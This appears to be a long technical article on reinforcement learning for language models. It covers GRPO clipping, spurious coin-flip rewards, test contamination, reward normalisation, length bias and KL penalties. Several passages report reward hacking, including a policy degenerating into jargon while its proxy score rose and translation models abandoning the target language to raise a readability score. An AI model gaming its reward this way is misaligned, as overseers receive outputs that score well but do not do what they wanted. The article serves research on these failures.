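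Entropy rises even though coin flips favour no direction, because raising and lowering a logit by the same amount can change entropy by different amounts. Suppose there are two possible tokens and one has a probability of 0.95, which gives an entropy of 0.199 nats. Raising that token's logit by 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.138, and lowering it by 0.5 raises the entropy to 0.278. The average of the two is 0.208, so random changes to the logit raise entropy on average. Chen and colleagues calculate that with two tokens this happens whenever the likelier one has a probability above 0.824. Closer to an even split, random changes lower entropy on average. Park and colleagues' formula leaves this effect out because it covers only the part of the change proportional to the step size.

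### Better maths from coin flips

A change in entropy does not necessarily make a model better or worse at any task. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) started the dispute over random rewards when they reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training with rewards assigned by coin flip had made a model much better at mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with no KL penalty, ε = 0.2 and 16 responses per prompt. They made eight updates per batch, so clipping could take effect. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

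| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses at random, instead of half, also produced gains of 15 to 20 points. Rewarding none had no effect because every advantage was then zero. But Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

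Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping amplifies a model's existing tendencies. The upper limit restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens but not of very likely ones, so training concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely. This helps only if the model's existing tendencies are good.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code fits this account. It writes Python in 65% of its solutions, although it can't run the code and has to predict the output. It gets 61% of problems right when it writes code and 28% when it doesn't. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half the observed gain. Other behaviours may account for some of the rest, since rewarding the model just for not repeating itself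 also improved its accuracy.

The Llama models and the base OLMo2-7B wrote no code, so training had no such behaviour to amplify. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 wrote code 98% of the time but performed worse when it did.

To test whether clipping was responsible, Shao and colleagues disabled it by removing it from the loss, or by either enlarging the minibatch or shrinking the batch so that each batch got a single update. Code use and accuracy both rose with clipping, but neither rose reliably in 650 steps without it.

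Those results are weaker than they look. The two versions with a single update per batch made only an eighth as many updates, so they may have changed less for that reason alone. Removing clipping from the loss is the fairer test, but the results varied greatly between random seeds. The average didn't improve, though some runs reached high accuracy without clipping. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but in a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues present the clipping bias as the explanation.

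### Was clipping responsible?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms on the same Qwen model. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient more closely, left accuracy roughly unchanged. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, but GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another.

They also used GRPO to train a policy to choose between two options with the same expected reward. The policy drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, which did not happen with the plain policy gradient. Unlike the plain gradient, GRPO both clips and divides by the standard deviation. Under coin-flip rewards, that division still leaves every response with an average advantage of zero, so clipping is the more likely cause. This supports Shao and colleagues' explanation that GRPO favours what is already likely. Whether this improves performance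 in mathematics, as their explanation also holds, depends on the model and seems to depend on luck as well.

Chen and colleagues reject the second half. They used Shao and colleagues' training data and main settings, and ran several trials with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also prove a bound implying that, with these settings, the unclipped learning signal is at least 17 times as large as the upper limit's correction to it.

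The bound is not decisive, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped signal points a different way at each step and mostly cancels out, while a consistent bias adds up. Random steps of size 17 typically cover a distance of $17\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ steps, and steps of size 1 in a fixed direction cover $n$. The fixed-direction steps overtake the random ones after 289 steps, and Shao and colleagues' main runs lasted 300. The real correction is surely less consistent than a fixed direction, and the ratio may be well above 17, but a small bias can still matter.

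Chen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. Like Shao and colleagues, they saw large gains in some runs without clipping, so gains don't require clipping. The two groups disagree about whether clipping makes gains more reliable. Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of a different training library, and this model's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt.

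Entropy does not explain the gains either. In Chen and colleagues' runs, accuracy sometimes improved while entropy rose and sometimes while it fell. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated and improved little.

Their own explanation is that stronger models benefit more. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, made steady early gains even on the harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved much less than the 7B model.

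To explain the pattern, they calculate how much advantage correct responses lose when coin flips replace correct rewards. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, the expected loss is

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

For a group of 16, this expression equals 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. But the expression also equals the total advantage that correct rewards would have given the correct responses. Random rewards therefore remove the whole signal on average, and a strong model loses less only because it had less to learn. The formula also gives the same loss when 2 of 16 responses are correct as when 14 are. It can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

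### Contaminated test data

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect reward checks, reports that when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training might therefore have made the Qwen model better at recalling answers without improving its ability to work them out.

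Tests on fresh problems support this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, but random rewards did not. In Shao and colleagues' own experiments, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the AIME 2024 competition, but the gains from all their spurious rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which was written after the models were released.

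Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations, because contamination concerns what the model already tends to do and clipping is one way training might amplify it. A model could both use code more often and recall more answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains because R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved too. But they acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement doesn't rule out recall. Their small Qwen model is more useful evidence because it may also be contaminated, yet it did not gain as much. This suggests that having seen the test is not enough to produce the larger gains.

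### The same responses and rewards, but different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* avoids known test problems by generating arithmetic word problems from templates. Its main comparison uses two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected data. Each version wrote four responses to each of 500 problems, and the researchers assigned coin-flip rewards. They trained both versions on both sets of responses, with 16 runs for each combination, using a training rule without clipping.

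| Responses written by | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

In one run, a model went from 13.5% to 80% accuracy after training on another model's responses, with rewards assigned by coin flip. The model that wrote the responses was right 2.5% of the time. The quality of the responses can't explain why the later version gained more than the earlier one, because both learned from the same responses.

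The difference in average gains is uncertain, however. No planned test of whether the later version gained more was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scores also depend heavily on how the evaluation program finds the answer. Models sometimes answered a question and then invented another, and the program could take a number from the invented one as the answer. Ignoring everything after the invented question changes the starting accuracies to 41.5% for the earlier version and 14.5% for the later one. By that measure, the later version still improved on average, but the earlier one got worse. Some of the measured gain could therefore be a change in how the model presents its answers.

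The researchers checked whether clipping had ever been active in their ordinary GRPO runs. In their three newer sets of experiments, at least one token was outside the clipping range in 1,057 of 434,000 steps, or 0.24%. Clipping affected the gradient in even fewer steps, because it removes a token's gradient only if the update would push that token further outside the range. In an older set of 55 runs, no token left the range in 27,500 steps. Yet five of the 15 coin-flip runs with four responses per prompt gained more than 10 points, and one rose from 16% to 85.5%.

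These runs made only one update per group of responses, so clipping had little chance to take effect. They therefore can't show how much clipping contributed in Shao and colleagues' experiments, which made eight updates per batch. The runs do confirm that random rewards can produce very large gains without clipping.

Even when the average gradient is zero, individual runs change at random. In some, the model develops a useful habit, such as stating the final answer clearly. In others, accuracy falls, and in one of the 15 runs it dropped from 21% to 1.5%. Large random changes can still raise the average when starting accuracy is low, because a model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5.

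Averages over a few seeds are unreliable. At one OLMo-2 checkpoint, eight runs with coin-flip rewards gained 26.8 points on average, but four of them accounted for nearly all of the gain. Across the 12 checkpoints from the second stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Most of these GRPO runs also included the K1 KL estimate in the loss, which has no average effect under ordinary sampling. But the researchers excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, so the K1 term could have had a small effect.

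The prompt affects how much a training run changes the model's score on real maths problems. The researchers trained a later OLMo-2 checkpoint on strings of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem. With the instruction, 16 of the 32 runs changed the score by more than 10 points, but only four of those 16 improved it. Without the instruction, none of the 32 runs changed it that much.

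### What a rising score shows

The theory, Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs and the experience with Clip-Higher together provide good evidence that clipping shifts entropy, but the evidence that this shift explains better maths scores is poor. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause of the gains open and notes that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A better test would compare many seeds with and without clipping, using the same number of updates in each run, and score the models on new problems.

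Whatever caused the improvement, the model can't have learned any mathematics from the coin flips, because they contained no information about it. Shao and colleagues got much of the same improvement without training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. Adding meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt raised it to 68.8%, two points below the result of training on coin flips. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone claiming that reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least beat the results of better prompting alone.

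The same caution applies when the reward is correct. On MATH-500, correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, but rewards assigned by coin flip produced a gain of 21.4 points in the same setup. Only the remaining 7.7 points can be credited to information about which answers were right, and even that figure depends on how much the results vary between seeds.

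## How do reward shaping and normalisation change the objective?

Engineers usually adjust the reward before using it in the update. They subtract averages, divide by standard deviations, cap high scores and penalise length. Some of these steps cannot change which policy is best, but others change it a great deal, even when the engineer only meant to make the numbers easier to work with.

### Changes that leave the optimum alone

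Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy. If $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y)+c(x)$, every policy's expected reward rises by the same amount. In the tilted distribution, the extra factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry score has no effect. A constant bonus per token, however, favours longer responses. At 0.001 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens gains 1 point, while a response of 100 tokens gains 0.1.

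Ng, Harada and Russell described a larger family of harmless changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Engineers often want to reward progress partway through a task, but a policy may then learn to collect the bonuses instead of finishing. Ng and colleagues mention a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles near the start. Their remedy, potential-based shaping, takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (here, the prompt plus the tokens so far) and adds to the reward at each step

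$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where γ is a discount factor, usually 1 for language models. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a response of $T$ tokens collapse to two terms:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first state, $s_0$, is the prompt $x$. If Φ is zero for every finished response, the total bonus is $-\Phi(x)$, which is constant for each prompt, so adding it doesn't change the optimal policy, whether or not there is a KL penalty. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

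Suppose a checker adds 0.1 for every valid line of a proof. A policy could raise its reward by padding the proof with trivial lines. The potential-based version adds the same 0.1 per line but subtracts the total at the end, so padding no longer raises the reward. The bonus can still make training less noisy. It changes the total reward from step $t$ onwards by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which does not depend on the next token, so it works as a baseline. GRPO uses only the total reward for each response, so potential-based shaping has no effect on it.

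### Reward scale and β

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant $c$ looks equally harmless, but it resets the KL penalty:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\text{KL}\right).$$

Multiplying the reward by c changes the optimal policy in the same way as dividing the penalty weight β by c. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, multiplying the rewards by 4 at β = 1 raises the optimal probability of the best answer from 6% to 84%, as would cutting β to 0.25. A published β therefore means little unless the paper also gives the scale of the reward.

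The reward scale can also drift during training. Some implementations divide the reward by a running standard deviation $s$, so the penalty weight is $s\beta$ in the original reward units. If the policy's scores become more similar and $s$ falls from 2 to 0.5, the penalty becomes four times weaker.

GRPO divides by a separate standard deviation for each group of responses. Multiplying the reward by a constant has no effect, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. The division also discards the size of the reward differences within a group. Rewards of 0.508, 0.503, 0.506 and 0.505 give the same advantages as the 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 in Lambert's example. This is a hazard with a learned reward model, because GRPO trains on tiny differences in reward between equally good answers as strongly as on large ones.

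### Why GRPO does not maximise the success rate

When every reward is 0 or 1, the effect of the division has an exact formula. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. In a large group, the mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

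GRPO therefore climbs the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average success rate. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, showed that changes to the advantage often amount to a different reward in this way. The short derivation comes from Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, who also work out the objectives behind other rules. The slope of each objective gives the weight it puts on a small gain in success rate:

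| Update rule | Objective for each prompt | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Divide by the variance instead | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| Imitate correct responses only | $\log p$ | 2 | 20 | 1.1 |

Suppose the policy solves one prompt 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training could raise either the first to 60% or the second to 12%. Improving the first prompt adds more to the average success rate. But it adds 0.20 to the arcsine objective, while improving the second adds 0.26, so GRPO favours improving the second.

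If the model could learn to solve every prompt, the choice among these four objectives would not affect the optimum, because all four are highest when $p=1$ for every prompt. Davis and Recht make this point and say they see no reason to prefer any of the alternatives to the plain success rate. The choice matters when prompts compete for the model's limited capacity, or when training stops before reaching the optimum, as it always does in practice.

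Very hard and very easy prompts don't dominate GRPO's updates, despite the figures in the table, because success rates near 0 or 1 are hard to move. If a single logit sets the success rate $p$, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, and GRPO's update has size $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The update size is 0.5 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.22 for one that it solves 5% of the time. Without division by the standard deviation, the sizes are 0.25 and 0.048, so the division narrows the ratio from about 5 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

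This explains why two seemingly contradictory criticisms of GRPO are both right. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that GRPO gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, compared with the gradient of the success rate. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares prompts with each other and objects that groups with moderate pass rates dominate the gradient.

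Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the size of the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates measured from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated what share of the gradient would come from problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. For very large groups, the division raises that share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, a common size, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

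Small groups weaken the effect because their responses are often all right or all wrong, which makes every advantage zero. For a group of eight and a prompt with success rate $p$, the chance of this is $p^8+(1-p)^8$, which is under 1% when $p$ is 50% but 66% when $p$ is 5%. Across Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would give no reward signal. *DAPO* discards such groups and samples others to fill the batch. If an engineer keeps them and the KL penalty is in the loss, the penalty is the only term acting on those prompts, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

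Extra weight on hard prompts could be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% without dividing by the standard deviation. But the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update, and part of the gap may come from larger steps. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so improving on one prompt could not worsen results on another, as it can in a language model.

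### Subtracting the KL penalty before or after the division

GRPO can subtract a KL penalty from the reward before or after normalising it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that the two orders give different objectives. Subtracting the penalty afterwards gives the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the success rate, minus β times the KL divergence. If the penalty is subtracted first, it affects the group's mean and standard deviation, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales reward and penalty together. The two orders agree only if the objective is linear in $p$, which the arcsine is not.

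The difference can be large when all responses in a group earn the same task reward. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct, each earning a reward of 1, and their log-ratios to the reference are 10, 12, 14 and 16. With β = 0.001, the penalised rewards are 0.990, 0.988, 0.986 and 0.984. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Any positive β gives the same advantages, because it cancels in the division. A penalty intended to be slight thus becomes the whole training signal for that prompt, as strong as the difference between right and wrong answers on other prompts. With Big-Math's mix of difficulties and groups of eight, this would happen in 44% of groups.

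GRPO collapsed on all three Qwen models tested (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters) when the penalty was subtracted from the reward before the division. Shah and colleagues trained stably with K1 in the reward, but they used a leave-one-out baseline, which normally involves no division. The collapse therefore seems to have come from combining the subtraction with the division, rather than from putting the penalty in the reward.

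The evidence for the paper's remedy, which normalises the reward first and then subtracts the KL penalty, including the KL from later tokens, is more mixed. On AIME 2024, the remedy gave the 30-billion-parameter model a 63.9% chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% with the usual KL term in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse with the remedy, at 41.1% compared with 46.5% with the usual term.

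### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so each token's weight is the advantage divided by the response's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this makes wrong answers longer. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, every token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. The update therefore pushes down the log-probability of the long answer a tenth as hard. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones.

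Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by length and standard deviation. The resulting update is proportional to the true gradient of the expected reward, at least on fresh samples. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and kept reasoning performance about the same. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, some of which predate GRPO, although PPO's written objective does not include it.

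DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and some of that growth may have come from the loss formula. Many people took the growth as a sign of developing reasoning.

How much averaging per response lengthens outputs is disputed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes longer outputs to training on incorrect responses, because a supervised method that used both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than one that used only correct ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that positive and negative contributions roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect, but that it does more harm in GSPO, the variant that clips whole responses. The starting model also seems to matter. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), averaging per response made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and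 the model's incorrect responses became much longer than its correct ones. Training was stable on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose responses to the same prompt varied less in length.

### Overconfident forecasts

Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort a model's probability estimates. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability $\hat p$ of an uncertain event. The reward was $\log\hat p$ if the event happened and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it did not, so the expected reward was highest when $\hat p$ equalled the true probability.

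Suppose an event has a true probability of 80% and a group contains forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90% for it. The standard deviation of their rewards is 0.10 if the event happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies the small gain from a bold forecast relative to the large loss.

| Forecast | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
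|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 80% | 0.023 | 0.08 |
| 90% | −0.021 | 0.70 |

GRPO reinforces the 90% forecast most, and the imbalance grows as forecasts rise. On simulated data, GRPO drove nearly every forecast to 1% or 99%. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 0.29 with GRPO, but at most 0.04 with PPO, a leave-one-out baseline, or GRPO without the division. Clipping made no difference. The problem was not visible in accuracy, because every method predicted the more likely outcome correctly 67% or 68% of the time.

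### Adding several rewards together

Many training runs add up several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for style. The reward that varies most within a group then dominates the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

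In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained to translate English into Japanese, with the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Readability varied more, and the model raised it by avoiding difficult Japanese words until, in some outputs, it stopped using Japanese at all. One output in English scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while a real Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.40 and 0.69. The English output has the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09, but multiplying the accuracy score by 10 reverses the order, so the ranking depends on how the two scores are scaled.

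When Llama was trained with GRPO to translate into Chinese, the share of its outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not help (70.7%), because the imbalance between the rewards is already present in their sum. Normalising each reward separately before adding them reduced the share to 5.6%. Penalising non-Chinese output under ordinary GRPO reduced it to 1.2%, which suggests that much of the problem came from a readability score that rewarded the wrong language.

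Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately, for a different reason. If one of two responses meets neither of two requirements, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one requirement or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, adds a proof that summing first hides any trade-off between responses with equal totals. I don't think hiding that trade-off is a flaw, because responses with equal totals are equally good if the objective is the sum. Normalising separately changes the objective, and for right-or-wrong rewards, training then maximises a sum of arcsines, one for each reward.

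Separate normalisation often helped in practice. On a tool-use benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced correctly formatted output 81% of the time with separate normalisation and 76% with GRPO. When the only change to GRPO was to remove the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format and scored 0%. Dr. GRPO's correction, which removes this division, is therefore not always safe with several rewards. One possible reason is that the division magnifies small differences in format among responses that tie on everything else.

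Liu, Dong and colleagues also report that changing the weights on different rewards had little effect on models' behaviour, which is close to what the written objective predicts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. With equal weights, GRPO lowered accuracy on AIME from 55.4% to 50.2% and raised the share of responses within the limit from 14.4% to 97.9%. That trade increases the weighted sum at any length weight above about 0.06, so if the engineers wanted accuracy to come first, all four weights were too high.

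### Rewards that level off

The changes so far mostly distort the objective by accident. Other transformations deliberately flatten the reward at high scores to limit reward hacking, where a policy raises its proxy reward without giving people what they want. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several of these. Their own method samples a response from the reference policy, subtracts its score and applies a sigmoid:

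$$r_{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

A response's centred score is its score minus that of the reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of the centred score is the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. The logarithm of a sigmoid, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for combining several rewards, was also tested. The table gives the gain in reward from improving the centred score, using illustrative clipping limits.

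| Transformation | From −8 to −4 | From −1 to 1 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Clip between −3 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Log-sigmoid | 3.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Clipping the reward removes all incentive to improve a response whose reward is outside the limits. With a sigmoid, the policy gains little reward for turning a terrible response into a bad one, or a good response into an excellent one. The log-sigmoid flattens the reward only among good responses, which makes it useful when several rewards are added together. For example, a response that scores 8 for helpfulness and −4 for safety has a raw total of 4, which beats the total of 3 for a response that scores 1.5 on both. With log-sigmoids the totals are −4.02 and −0.40, so high helpfulness no longer makes up for poor safety.

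Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and each transformation. They then measured how often a judge model preferred the result to the supervised starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an adjustment for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
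| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score led to severe reward hacking. The proxy reward kept rising while the policy's responses degenerated, in one case into a stream of aerospace jargon. Clipping failed, probably because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce hacking in a separate test.

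Much of the sigmoid's benefit may come from a stronger KL penalty, and these results don't show that its shape matters. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is linear. It divides the reward by the range of scores, which is the same as multiplying β by that range, and it came within four points of the sigmoid. Standardising is also linear, but it divides by a much smaller number, and it failed. All the runs used a β of 0.005, and Fu and colleagues found separately that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate.

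The sigmoid strengthens the penalty more as a response's score rises above the reference's. Its slope is 0.25 when the two scores are equal and 0.018 when the response scores four points higher, so the penalty acts as if β were 4 times larger in the first case and 57 times larger in the second. This makes sense if high scores are the least reliable. In these experiments, the reward model's predicted preference tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 80%. During a second pass through the training data, the sigmoid's win rate held up while that of min-max rescaling declined. A bounded reward also stops rare, enormous scoring errors from dominating the optimum, a problem the next section covers.

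The sigmoid helped less with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while the run with the sigmoid ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, with a win rate of 84% against 81% for the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid mainly helps by stabilising the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, which GRPO doesn't have. Another possible explanation is that GRPO's normalisation undoes the sigmoid's flattening of high scores. For example, four responses that score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference have sigmoids between 0.982 and 0.999. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, so the policy still gets a full-sized push towards higher scores.

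Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

### Length penalties

Reward models often favour long responses for poor reasons. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to correlate with length, even with balanced training data. Engineers respond by penalising length directly, and the form of the penalty determines which differences in length affect the policy's reward.

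Subtracting λ from the reward for each token multiplies a response's probability under the optimal policy by $e^{-\lambda|y|/\beta}$, where $|y|$ is its length, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.01, 500 extra tokens make a response about 150 times less likely unless they raise its reward, and an increase of 0.05 exactly offsets the penalty. The penalty is the same whether the extra tokens are padding or a necessary step.

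A length reward with a fixed limit, such as the 4,000 tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment, changes only when a response crosses the limit. It also rewards short wrong answers. During training, the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped.

Liu, Dong and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the length reward only to correct answers, so shortening a wrong answer earned no extra reward. With GRPO, this change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the 55.4% it had before training. When they also normalised each reward separately, accuracy reached 57.7%, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 85.6% before training.

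## Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

A KL penalty reduces reward hacking in many experiments, though often only by stopping the policy early, and for some rewards no penalty weight is large enough to prevent hacking. Unlike bounded rewards and length penalties, which limit hacking by changing the score, this older defence leaves the score unchanged.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

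Measuring reward hacking requires some access to the intended reward, and collecting human judgements at every stage of training would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

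The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For policies trained with PPO, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.3, the gold score would peak at a KL of 106 nats and fall back to its starting value at 786. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their policies could go further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

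Those runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the proxy score at a given KL rose but the gold score stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL, much as stopping the run sooner would have done. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also note that PPO's own limit on each update slows the drift from the starting model, and that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why.

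Stopping early is still valuable if the engineer knows when to stop. Ordinary RLHF has no gold score, so the engineer has to choose a penalty weight or a KL target some other way.

### How much drift can the data support?

The curve also fits results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting for response length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

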